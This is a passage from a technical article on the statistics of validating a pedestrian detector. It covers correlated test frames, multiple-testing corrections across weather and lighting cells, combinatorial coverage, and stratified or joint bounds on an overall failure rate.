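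Sequences recorded on the same night are also correlated. If frames from different sequences of the same night have a correlation of only 0.02, recording s sequences of m frames per night adds m(s − 1) × 0.02 to the design effect. Ninety-five sequences from five wet nights are then equivalent to about 140 independent frames, compared with 299 without this correlation. Spread over 19 nights, they are equivalent to about 240.

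A single night has a ceiling of its own. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people's preference ratings, solves the variance formula for the number of observations that one correlated group must supply to match n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − r) / (1 − n₀r).

The required number of frames goes to infinity as n₀r approaches 1. If all frames come from one night and any two of them have a correlation of 0.002, the testers need 743 frames to match 299 independent ones. At a correlation of 1/299, or about 0.0033, no number of frames is enough.

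### Estimating the correlation

The usual estimator compares the variation between sequences with the variation within them. BMS is the between-sequence mean square, which is m times the variance of the sequences' failure rates. WMS is the within-sequence mean square, the average variance of the frame scores inside a sequence. In the form given in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, with m for the group size, the estimate is

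r = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (m − 1) × WMS).

Suppose an earlier version of the detector ran on 50 sequences of 40 frames and missed 40 of the 2,000 frames. Forty-five sequences had no misses, and the other five had 19, 11, 6, 3 and 1. The between-sequence mean square (BMS) is then 0.253 and the within-sequence mean square (WMS) is 0.0137, so the intraclass correlation r is 0.30. The 2,000 frames give about as much information as 156 independent frames, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2.6 percent to about 5 percent.

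This estimate comes from very few sequences. Without the one that had 19 misses, r would be 0.17. The same review notes that the estimator tends to come out too low, which makes the design effect too small and the bound too optimistic. Testers should therefore plan with a value above the estimate. Sampling error can even make the estimate negative. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, which uses this method on hospital data, sets negative estimates to zero.

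Published correlations for yes-or-no outcomes may not be on the scale the design effect needs, which is the correlation between the outcomes themselves. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives a formula that replaces the within-group variance with π²/3, which yields the correlation between hidden continuous scores behind the outcomes. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a hidden-score correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an outcome correlation of about 0.025, so using the hidden-score correlation by mistake would raise the design effect from 2 to 12.7.

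The correlation also changes with the failure rate, as *Is the R coefficient of interest in cluster randomized trials* (2020) points out for medical trials. A correlation measured on an early detector that misses one pedestrian in ten may not hold for a later one that misses one in a hundred.

Another way to allow for dependence is the cluster bootstrap. The testers draw whole sequences at random from their data, with replacement, recompute the failure rate, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results includes the effect of dependence between frames. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) resamples whole episodes for its 1,643 test cases, and its intervals cover sampling error but not any bias in the detector that scored the cases. *TRACE* (2026), a work on understanding long videos, resamples its 600 test questions individually and uses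 resampling by video as a check, since some videos supply several questions. Neither the bootstrap nor the mean squares help when a test has no misses, because every resample also has no misses and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero.

### Why the design effect is only approximate for a clean run

The design effect corrects the variance of an observed failure rate, but a zero-failure test depends on the probability that a bad detector produces no misses, which r does not determine. For example, with 40 frames per sequence and r = 0.3, ruling out a detector with a 1 percent failure rate at 95 percent confidence takes 42 clean sequences if the sequences' own failure rates follow a beta distribution. It takes 96 if the misses always come in groups of about 13 in a few sequences, which is the most that any pattern with the same p and r requires.

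The 95 sequences from the design effect are thus close to the worst case if r is right. An error in r matters more, because the testers need 183 sequences at r = 0.6 and 299 at r = 1.

For one long recording, a model of consecutive frames fits better. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use one with a failure rate x and a probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

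(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, this is the formula for independent tests. For x = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, it gives these numbers:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (λ) | Average run of misses | Clean frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 frame | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 591 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 2,956 |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 5,912 |
| 1 | unlimited | no number is enough |

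In the last row, the detector either fails on everything or succeeds on everything, and it has a 99 percent chance of passing a test of any length.

Salako and Zhao then consider a Bayesian assessor who slightly doubts that the tests are independent. In their example, the target is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, as for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, and the assessor gives a 5 percent chance to positively correlated tests. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, while an assessor who is sure of independence approaches certainty. An excellent system would produce an extremely long run without failures, but so would tests that are all easy in the same way, or a checker that cannot detect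 failures. Doubts about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, made no visible difference.

The result describes a worst case, because the pessimistic assessor assigns all the doubt to the most damaging kind of dependence. It applies only to tests without failures. In a perception test, engineers can reduce the doubt by recording on more nights and in more streets.

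### Counting sequences or runs of misses

Testers who don't trust any value of r can treat each sequence as one independent unit. A sequence passes if the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame. If 299 sequences all pass, the probability that a sequence contains a miss is at most 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the sequences are equally long, the same bound applies to the frame failure rate, however correlated the frames within a sequence are.

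Counting each sequence as one trial requires 11,960 frames instead of 3,800, about three times as many as the design effect calls for at r = 0.3. A single missed frame also makes the whole sequence count as a failure, which raises the required number of sequences from 299 to 473. Testers can limit this increase by scoring each sequence by the fraction of its frames that failed and applying the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. One missed frame in a 40-frame sequence then adds 0.025 to the total loss, and the required number of sequences rises only to 313.

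Another option is to count runs of misses. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, consider LiDAR and radar sensors that scan many times a second. They group the causes of error by duration. A gust of rain, a low sun or a poorly reflecting object lasts for seconds and causes errors in succession. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the overall error rate, so they calculate a separate rate for each kind of weather.

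An error in one scan is usually harmless, because driver assistance systems react only to information that persists over several scans. Berk and colleagues therefore count runs of at least two, three or more erroneous scans. Such runs are rare and, over long periods, almost independent, so testers can use a standard model for rare events. The model gives a rate per hour, so the limit must also be per hour. To show fewer than one such run in 10 million hours with 95 percent probability, testers need to drive 19.2 million hours without any, which is impractical.

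Berk and colleagues also calculate an example in which three identical sensors vote and the system fails when at least two are wrong. If the sensors' errors are independent, 40 hours of testing per sensor would be enough to meet the same target. With a correlation of 0.0001 between the sensors, it takes up to 5,900 hours, and with full dependence it again takes 19.2 million. They expect that proving the correlation is small would require separate test drives.

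Sorting inputs into cells removes part of the shared cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the driving scenario as a common cause of sensor errors and estimates each sensor's performance separately per scenario. A stationary object, for instance, may be hard for several sensors at once. In the pedestrian example, all night-rain frames share darkness and rain, so these conditions no longer create a correlation inside the cell, but having the same man in forty frames still does.

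### One data set counted in two ways

In an October 2026 study, Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit matters. Each of their car detectors consists of four PointPillars networks trained from different random starts. Two indicators measure a detection's uncertainty: how much the four boxes disagree, and how low the networks' confidence is that an object is there. The system rejects every detection whose indicator is above a threshold, to keep the average share of wrong detections among the rest within the limit.

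Patel and Jung chose the threshold on data from one condition, using a method that keeps the share of wrong detections within a set limit with 95 percent confidence, and then tested it unchanged in another. They ran eight such transfers, going in both directions between near and far distance on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Before seeing any outcome, they fixed limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 as targets, and added 0.05 and 0.1 as exploratory limits. Within a dataset, they used 10 percent of the frames to set up candidate thresholds, 45 percent to select one and 45 percent to test it. They repeated the random division five times.

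At a limit of 0.01, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 units without a wrong detection, and testing it takes 368. The test needs more because it splits the 5 percent error probability equally between an upper and a lower bound. At 0.001, selection alone takes 2,995 units, which is more than even the number of frames in any condition, so no condition could have met the two stricter targets.

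Patel and Jung ran the evaluation once with frames as units and once with whole recordings, which are drives in KITTI and scenes of about 20 seconds in nuScenes. The zero-failure formula gives the lowest limit that each test part could have supported if it had contained no wrong detections:

| Test part | Frames | Lowest limit by frames | Recordings | Lowest limit by recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
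| nuScenes, near distance | 2,209 | 0.17% | 67 | 5.4% |
| nuScenes, rain | 414 | 0.9% | 9 to 12 | 26% to 34% |
| KITTI, near distance | 1,500 | 0.25% | 21 | 16% |

Eight transfers, two indicators, five divisions and the three loosest limits give 240 outcomes. The test reached a decision in 168 of them with frames as units, but only in the 5 mentioned earlier with recordings as units. Those 5 were all on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 0.1, and in each the test showed that the target was met. With recordings as units, the test could not confirm any target limit and never showed that a limit was exceeded.

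Patel and Jung acknowledge that counting frames overstates the evidence, but they leave estimating the dependence between frames to future work. Counting recordings instead may understate the evidence. A nuScenes scene has about 40 annotated frames, half a second apart, so the 67 test scenes hold some 2,700 frames. At r = 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 210 independent frames, fewer than the 368 needed. They would be enough if r were below about 0.16.

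They also split the data by recording while still counting frames, which separates the effect of the split from that of the count. Every transfer that had clearly exceeded a limit in the frame evaluation did so again, so the lost decisions came from the smaller count. The split did matter when they tested thresholds in the same condition that had supplied them. None of 112 outcomes wrongly showed an exceeded limit when they split frames at random, compared with 5 of 113 when they kept each recording whole, which is within the 7.5 percent that the method permits. The result of zero is weak evidence because neighbouring frames of one scene had landed in both parts of the data.

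Patel and Jung state several further limits to the study:

- nuScenes scenes cut from one continuous drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather, so even the number of scenes may be too high.
- Each recording has equal weight, so the result describes the average over frames only if long and short recordings have the same error rate on average.
- They added the evaluation by recordings after fixing the original plan.
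- They tested one kind of network and one class of object, and the nuScenes networks had only about half their planned training and found fewer than half of the annotated cars.

The arithmetic of the count still holds, but the individual decisions about distance and rain are based on frames, so they are leads to follow up with more recordings.

### A procedure for dependent frames

1. Choose the unit before recording. It should be the largest block of data that shares something likely to affect the detector. That is at least the sequence, and often the whole drive or night.
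2. Keep all frames of a unit together when dividing data between training, threshold selection and testing.
3. Report the number of frames and the number of units for every cell, with the bound that follows from each.
4. Estimate the effective sample size, and give the value of r and where it came from.

For the night-rain cell, the report of a clean test could look like this:

| What the testers count | Number | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
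|---|---|---|
| Frames | 3,800 | 0.08% |
| Effective frames at r = 0.3 | 299 | 1.0% |
| Sequences | 95 | 3.1% |
| Nights | 19 | 15% |

A test with no failures gives no estimate of r, so testers have to take r from an earlier detector or from a stricter definition of failure that produces some misses. They should also show how the bound changes with r. For these 3,800 frames, the bound is 0.4 percent at r = 0.1 and 1.9 percent at r = 0.6. If the safety argument holds only at the low end of that range, the next recordings should come from new nights.

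## Making claims about many cells at once

The pedestrian detector's developers will want to make claims about all six cells. Suppose they test 299 independent inputs in each cell, or enough sequences to be equivalent. A cell whose true failure rate is above 1 percent then has up to a 5 percent chance of passing. The developers' chance of being wrong depends on whether they claim that every cell meets the limit, that certain cells meet it, or that all six bounds hold at the same time.

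### "Every cell meets its limit"

The testers make this claim only if the detector passes in all six cells. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proves that they can then test each cell at the full error probability d. Suppose the claim is false, so that at least one cell, b, has a failure rate above its limit. To make the claim, the testers need a pass in every cell, including b, so

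P(the detector passes in all cells) ≤ P(it passes in b) ≤ d.

The testers therefore need 299 clean inputs per cell, or 1,794 in total, with no correction for the number of cells. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because all six cells must pass (the intersection) to rule out the possibility that any cell is above its limit (the union).

The proof doesn't require the cells to be independent, so the same car on the same streets can supply frames for several cells. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of these properties are probably correlated, and a realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to build, but the test needs only one valid rule for each property. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996)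 applies the idea to trials that compare two versions of a drug.

The chance of a wrong claim comes close to 5 percent when one cell is just above the limit and the others are almost perfect. If all six cells were just above it and the tests were independent, the detector would pass in every cell with a probability of 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), on planning experiments with several outcomes, calls the test conservative for this reason. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that researchers may raise the error probability of the single tests to make up for their low power. This seems unwise for a pedestrian detector, because a tester should expect near-perfect results by day and one weak cell at night. With an error probability of 20 percent, 161 inputs without a failure would be enough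 for each cell, but a detector with one such weak cell would pass one time in five.

The same proof still gives a useful bound if the detector misses someone. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in night-rain and none elsewhere, giving a bound of 1.6 percent for night-rain and 1.0 percent for each of the other five cells. The testers can state at 95 percent confidence that no cell has a failure rate above 1.6 percent. This claim is wrong only if the bound for the cell with the highest true failure rate is too low, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

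### Good detectors that fail somewhere

A good detector is more likely to fail when it must pass six tests instead of one. If its true failure rate is 0.2 percent in every cell, it passes one 299-input test 55 percent of the time and all six about 3 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing all six, it would have to miss no more than about one pedestrian in 17,000.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), on online experiments that compare two versions of a product, explains that only the chance of rejecting a good product needs adjusting in tests of this kind. For the detector, this means larger tests that allow some failures:

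| Failures allowed per cell | Inputs per cell | Inputs in all | One cell passes | All six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,794 | 55% | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,838 | 76% | 19% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,768 | 87% | 43% |
| 3 | 773 | 4,638 | 93% | 64% |
| 6 | 1,182 | 7,092 | 99% | 94% |

The last two columns assume that every cell has a true failure rate of 0.2 percent and that the tests are independent. A developer who expects this failure rate should plan for about 7,000 inputs, because with 1,794 at least one cell will almost certainly fail.

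### "These cells meet the limit"

Suppose the detector passes in four cells and fails in night-rain and night-fog. The testers want to claim that the four passing cells meet the limit. The intersection-union argument doesn't apply to this claim, because the testers would be clearing whichever cells happened to pass.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, an introductory text, gives the chance of at least one wrong clearance among M independent cells that are all just above the limit:

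1 − (1 − d)^M.

For six cells this is about 26 percent. For 1,024 cells it is practically 100 percent, and about 51 of them would pass wrongly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability by the number of cells, so each cell has to pass at d/M. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any wrong clearance is at most M × d/M = d. This holds for any dependence between the cells. The zero-failure formula becomes

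n_c ≥ ln(d/M) / ln(1 − L),

which gives 477 inputs per cell for six cells, or 2,862 in total. If the cells' results are independent, the testers can use the slightly larger error probability 1 − (1 − d)^(1/M), which is Šidák's correction. It lowers the number to 475, too small a saving to be worth the extra assumption.

Holm's method clears every cell that Bonferroni clears, and sometimes more. For each cell, the testers compute the probability that a component with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would do at least as well as the detector did. They compare the smallest of these p-values with d/6, the next with d/5, and so on up to d, clearing cells until they reach a p-value that is too large. Suppose that B cells are above their limits. With probability at least 1 − d, all B of them have p-values above d/B. The testers reach the first of these after at most M − B good cells, so they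 compare it with at most d/B and stop without clearing any of the B cells.

Under Holm's method, six clean cells can all pass with unequal amounts of data:

| Place in the order | Error probability | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83% | 477 |
| 2 | 1.00% | 459 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 437 |
| 4 | 1.67% | 408 |
| 5 | 2.50% | 368 |
| 6 | 5.00% | 299 |

The total is 2,448 inputs, and the testers can give the smallest sample to night-fog, where data are hardest to get. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in the cell with 477 inputs, no cell passes. The smallest p-value is then 0.99 percent, from the cell with 459 clean inputs, which is above the 0.83 percent threshold.

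Testers can keep 299 inputs per cell if they order the cells before the test and stop at the first one that fails. They can wrongly clear a cell only if the detector passes in the first listed cell whose true failure rate is above its limit, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. If the order is day-dry, night-dry, day-rain, night-rain, day-fog, night-fog and the first miss is in night-rain, testers can clear the first three cells but neither fog cell, however well the detector did there.

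*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a test used for a claim about one hypothesis keeps its stated error probability, however many other tests were run. A correction is necessary only for a joint claim that any one of several tests could wrongly support. An engineer who only wants to know about night-rain therefore needs no correction, and 299 clean inputs are enough. A release decision does need one, because the vehicle will drive in every cell on the list, and one wrongly cleared cell is enough to put pedestrians at risk.

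### "All these bounds hold together"

Readers may use all the bounds in a table of cells at once. If the testers compute each of six bounds at 95 percent confidence and the cells are independent, up to 26 percent of such tables will contain at least one bound below the true failure rate. Computing each bound at an error probability of d/6, with d = 0.05, lowers this to at most 5 percent. With 299 inputs per cell and no failures, each bound is then 1.6 percent instead of 1.0. Bringing the bounds back to 1 percent takes 477 inputs per cell without a failure, by the Bonferroni formula.

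Holm's method doesn't help here because it shows which cells the testers can clear at a given limit but doesn't give a failure-rate bound for each one. Hemerik notes that Bonferroni and Šidák have simple matching confidence intervals but most other methods do not.

### How the total grows with the attributes

Each extra attribute multiplies the number of cells, while the Bonferroni correction grows only with its logarithm. Suppose the developers also want to separate inputs by distance, by how much of the person is hidden and by posture, and that each of the five attributes has four values. For a limit of 1 percent and no failures, the numbers are:

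| Attributes | Cells | Total at 299 per cell | Inputs per cell, corrected | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,196 | 437 | 1,748 |
| 2 | 16 | 4,784 | 574 | 9,184 |
| 3 | 64 | 19,136 | 712 | 45,568 |
| 4 | 256 | 76,544 | 850 | 217,600 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 306,176 | 988 | 1,011,712 |

Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells by four and adds about 138 inputs to every cell's test. With five attributes, correcting for claims about many cells at once multiplies the total number of inputs by 3.3. Without the correction, the testers would still need more than 300,000 independent inputs.

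More precise claims need even more tests. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) calculate how many tests it takes to check a claimed failure rate of 5 percent to within half a percentage point. Even with a 20 percent chance of error in either direction, one cell needs at least 9,326 tests, so 1,024 cells would need about 9.5 million. They consider this excessive for a whole ODD and suggest generating test data and using better estimators.

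Testers with very many cells could also tolerate a few mistakes. Hemerik describes a version of Bonferroni that limits the chance of ten or more wrong clearances, instead of one or more, by giving each cell ten times the error probability. For 1,024 cells, this lowers the requirement from 988 inputs to 759. But up to nine cleared cells may then be above the limit, and the testers won't know which ones.

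### Bounds for pairs of attributes

Testers can avoid most of the million inputs by making claims about pairs of attributes. Five attributes form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 two-attribute cells. For example, one cell covers night and rain at any distance and in any posture. With the Bonferroni correction, each cell needs 804 clean inputs.

These cells overlap, which greatly reduces the data needed. As *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) explains, every input contains one value combination for each choice of attributes, so here each input counts towards ten two-attribute cells. A list of 16 inputs can contain every pair of values exactly once. Repeating such a list 804 times, with new images each time, takes 12,864 inputs, about one eightieth of the million. The Bonferroni correction allows for any dependence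 between cells, so it remains valid when they share inputs.

The night-rain bound applies to the mix of distances, postures and degrees of occlusion in the test. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that lists covering all pairs leave the remaining factors unconstrained. If the testers repeat the same 16 combinations 804 times, all their night-rain inputs share one distance, one posture and one degree of occlusion, and the bound applies only to that combination. If they rotate through 64 different lists, each of the 64 combinations of the other three attributes appears 12 or 13 times in the night-rain cell. The bound then applies to an even mix, which can still differ from the mix on the road.

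Suppose that on rainy nights the detector misses 2.5 percent of people in the farthest distance band and 0.1 percent in each of the other three. With equal numbers of inputs from each band, its failure rate is 0.7 percent, which meets the limit. But if 60 percent of night-rain inputs on the road come from the farthest band, the true rate is 1.54 percent.

The testers cannot correct this within the 12,864 inputs, because using equal numbers of night-near and night-far inputs sets the distance mix at night regardless of the mix on the road. To give every two-attribute cell its road mix, they could collect the 804 inputs for each cell separately and count each input toward only one cell, which takes 128,640 inputs.

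Even with the right mix, a bound on a pair's failure rate may not hold for each combination within the pair. If the 64 combinations inside night-rain were equally common, one of them could have a failure rate of 64 percent while the rate for the whole pair stayed at 1 percent.

### What one input per combination proves

Software testers often run the list of 16 inputs only once. Such a list is called a covering array, which *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes as the smallest set of test cases that contains every combination of a chosen number of parameters. The paper also cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90 percent of software failures. One test per combination works well when a faulty combination fails every time.

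A detector that has trouble on rainy nights may still find 97 of 100 pedestrians in those conditions. A single input would reveal the problem 3 percent of the time, and it would take 99 inputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

If the one input in a cell succeeds, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 on that cell's failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. Correcting for all 160 two-attribute cells raises the bound to 99.97 percent. If all 16 inputs succeed, the testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the average failure rate over those 16 combinations is at most 17 percent.

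*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that combinatorial testing uses set theory where machine learning traditionally uses probability theory. Its coverage measure is the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set, so it does not depend on how often the component fails. Coverage is still useful for finding conditions that nobody has recorded.

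Estimating an overall failure rate from a suite's pass rate is also a problem, because a combinatorial suite contains rare and common combinations about equally often. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on images chosen from COCO, a large public collection, to cover combinations of two, three or four attributes. For this reason, the results did not reproduce the quality figures from a random sample of the same size. Combinatorial testing would reproduce the developer's figures if the detector failed equally often in every cell, but few detectors do, so their conclusion that it never will is only a little too strong.

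In a second experiment they used a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, with a stated accuracy of about 95.5 percent. An even selection of test images gave a clearly different accuracy. Selecting images by how common each single attribute is gave a result much closer to the stated one, and including the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. They drew all these test sets from the training data, so the experiment isolates the effect of the mix of images and does not measure how well the network does on new ones.

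### Cells picked out after seeing the results

A miss in a covering suite can also mislead. If the testers try one input in each of the 1,024 cells, and the detector's failure rate is 1 percent everywhere, they should expect about ten misses. A detector with a failure rate below 5 percent fails on a single input less than 5 percent of the time. If the testers considered each miss alone, they would therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in its cell is at least 5 percent, and they would be wrong each time.

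Searching the data for good results has the same effect. Suppose testers divide their night-rain data into 20 separate groups of 299 inputs, using features such as street, clothing and time of night, and the failure rate is exactly 1 percent in every group. The chance that at least one group has no misses is 64 percent. If the testers then report that group as if they had planned to test it, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

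Developers who drop a failed cell face this problem too. If the detector fails in night-fog, they may exclude foggy nights from the ODD and claim that every remaining cell meets the limit. They would have dropped any other cell that failed, so the claim is about the cells that passed, and it needs the Bonferroni or Holm correction or another method for such claims. After a corrected test, the developers can drop any cells, because the guarantee covers every cleared cell at once. Hemerik also describes methods that give, for every set of cells, a lower bound on how many of them meet the limit, so testers can choose a set after seeing the data.

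Testers also have to fix the confidence level beforehand. One miss in 299 inputs supports the 1 percent limit at about 80 percent confidence. If testers lower their requirement to 80 percent after such a result, they will accept a detector whose failure rate is exactly 1 percent about 20 percent of the time.

Otherwise, the testers need fresh data. They can use the first results to choose cells, then draw new inputs for those cells only. Because the choice doesn't depend on the new results, they correct only for the cells they chose. Ten cells require 528 clean inputs each, or 5,280 in total. Patel and Jung split their data in this way. The conference paper that their study extends selected thresholds on all the frames and had no separate data for testing them.

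Fresh data on the ten chosen cells leave the other 1,014 with one input each and an upper bound of 95 percent.

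## Combining the cells into one failure rate

The 1 percent limit in the pedestrian example came from an allowance for all of the vehicle's driving. To compare the detector with that allowance, the testers need one failure rate for the six cells together. The true overall rate is the average of the cell rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs:

p = Σ w_c × p_c.

The stratified estimate puts the observed rate of each cell in place of the unknown one:

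p̂ = Σ w_c × k_c/n_c.

Suppose the testers try 299 independent inputs in each cell and the detector misses 18 pedestrians.

| Cell | Share w_c | Misses in 299 | Observed rate | Contribution to p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day-dry | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| day-rain | 0.12 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.040% |
| day-fog | 0.03 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.030% |
| night-dry | 0.19 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.064% |
| night-rain | 0.05 | 4 | 1.34% | 0.067% |
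| night-fog | 0.01 | 9 | 3.01% | 0.030% |
| Sum | 1.00 | 18 | | 0.23% |

Dividing 18 misses by 1,794 inputs gives 1.0 percent, over four times the stratified estimate. A third of the test inputs show fog, compared with 4 percent in operation, so the plain average gives the hardest cells far too much weight.

Without weights, the combined estimate can be too high or too low, as it was for the two testers in Wiesbrock's example with dogs and cats. Either tester could have reached the true accuracy of 90.7 percent by weighting the accuracy on dogs by 3/7 and the accuracy on cats by 4/7. Wiesbrock recommends this for test results that a developer already has, since sorting old test images into cells takes less work than collecting a new representative set. Patel and Jung cite CUBICS, a method that weights Bayesian estimates for each driving situation in the same way.

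Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from a representative sample. If the cells' inputs are independent of one another, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ w_c² × p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c.

For the tester with 100 dogs and 900 cats, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 pictures in the German proportions, it would be 0.9 points, so this tester's estimate is only as precise as one from about 325 representative pictures. For this reason, Wiesbrock warns that re-weighting changes the significance levels.

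The variance formula is useful for planning, but it gives a poor upper bound when failures are rare. In the pedestrian example, using the observed rates in place of the true ones gives a standard error of 0.085 percentage points and a normal upper bound of 0.37 percent. The day-dry cell had no misses, so it adds nothing to the estimated variance. But a failure rate of 1 percent in that cell is still compatible with 299 inputs and no misses, and that rate alone would add 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

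### Bounds after a clean test

Now suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in all 299 inputs of every cell. The testers can bound the overall rate at 95 percent confidence in several ways:

| Method | Inputs | Upper bound | Needs the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of Bonferroni-corrected cell bounds | 299 per cell | 1.6% | only if the bounds differ |
| Largest uncorrected cell bound | 299 per cell | 1.0% | no |
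| Joint bound | 299 per cell | 0.60% | yes |
| Joint bound | 1,794 spread by share | 0.17% | yes |

The weighted sum averages the six cells' bounds, each computed at an error probability of d/6, which is 1.6 percent here. It allows for all six true rates being at their bounds at once, although a detector with those rates would get through the whole test without a miss only about three times in ten trillion. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a paper on sampling from several groups, cites work by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) that treats corrected group bounds as unnecessarily conservative when only an overall average is needed.

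The uncorrected bound of 1.0 percent on the combined failure rate relies on the same argument as the claim that every cell meets its limit. At 95 percent confidence, no cell has a failure rate above 1.0 percent. The combined rate is an average of the cell rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

The joint bound asks how bad the overall rate could be without making the clean test implausible. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, developed it for nuclear protection systems, which must shut a reactor down after any of several kinds of incident. The kinds of incident correspond to the cells, and testers may have simulated them in different proportions from those at the plant. The probability of a clean test is

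P(no failures) = Π (1 − p_c)^n_c.

The testers consider every combination of six failure rates for which this probability is at least d, and take the largest weighted average Σ w_c × p_c among them as the bound. The true weighted average can exceed this bound only if the true combination is not among those considered, and in that case a clean test had a probability below 5 percent.

A computer can find the maximum, but a short derivation shows where it comes from. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the probability of a clean test is at most exp(−Σ n_c × p_c). Every combination in the set therefore satisfies

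Σ n_c × p_c ≤ ln(1/d).

The product n_c × p_c is the expected number of misses in cell c, so at 95 percent confidence the detector can have at most about three expected misses in the whole test. Each expected miss in cell c adds w_c/n_c to the overall rate. The worst detector puts all three in the cell where this ratio is largest, which gives

U = ln(1/d) × max(w_c/n_c).

In the pedestrian example, that cell is day-dry, and the bound is 2.996 × 0.60/299 = 0.60 percent. The exact maximum is 0.598 percent, which occurs when the detector misses about 1 percent of pedestrians on dry days and none in any other condition.

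If the testers divide the same 1,794 inputs in proportion to each cell's share, w_c/n_c is 1/1,794 in every cell and the bound falls to 0.17 percent, the same as for a plain random sample. Night-fog then has only 18 inputs, so the bound on its own failure rate is 15 percent.

With 299 inputs per cell, the overall bound is as tight as one from about 498 random inputs. Bishop and Povyakalo explain this by sorting the tests into relevant and surplus ones. The relevant tests are all 299 day-dry inputs, 60 from day-rain, 15 from day-fog, 95 from night-dry, 25 from night-rain and 5 from night-fog, which together match the mix on the road. The other 1,295 or so are surplus and improve only the bounds of their own cells.

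An older formula by Ehrenberger multiplies ln(1/d) by the variance-like sum of w_c²/n_c. For the pedestrian example it gives a bound of 0.41 percent, which is too low. A detector could reach this overall rate by missing 0.69 percent of day-dry pedestrians and no others. It would then have a 13 percent chance of passing the test without a miss, although the stated error probability is 5 percent. Bishop and Povyakalo show that the formula is valid only if the test inputs follow the operational shares across the cells that occur in operation.

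The approximation is too pessimistic when the deciding cell has very few inputs. Suppose the testers had only one night-fog input and 299 in each other cell. The largest ratio is 0.01/1, and the formula gives 3.0 percent, three times the 1 percent that night-fog would contribute if the detector failed there every time. The exact maximum is 1.08 percent. Bishop and Povyakalo advise at least ln(1/d) inputs in the deciding cell, which means 3 at 95 percent confidence and 5 at 99 percent.

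### When the detector missed someone

For a test with failures, testers can borrow a method from public health. Statisticians who compare death rates between regions weight the rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population, which is the same calculation as the stratified estimate. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, examined several upper limits for such rates. The most cautious, by Fay and Feuer, works as follows:

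1. Compute y = Σ (w_c/n_c) × k_c, which is the stratified estimate, and v = Σ (w_c/n_c)² × k_c, which estimates its variance.
2. Add one imaginary failure in the cell with the largest w_c/n_c. If m is that ratio, y becomes y + m and v becomes v + m².
3. Take the 95 percent point of a gamma distribution with this mean and variance.

With the 18 misses in the table, the mean is 0.43 percent, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points and the upper bound is 0.84 percent. The detector therefore meets an overall limit of 1 percent, although it missed 3 percent of the pedestrians in night-fog. With no failures, the method reduces to the approximate joint bound, ln(1/d) × max(w_c/n_c).

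How much a miss raises the bound depends on the cell it occurs in. In a test with no other misses, one miss in night-fog leaves the bound at 0.60 percent after rounding, while one in day-dry raises it to 0.95 percent and two in day-dry raise it to 1.26 percent.

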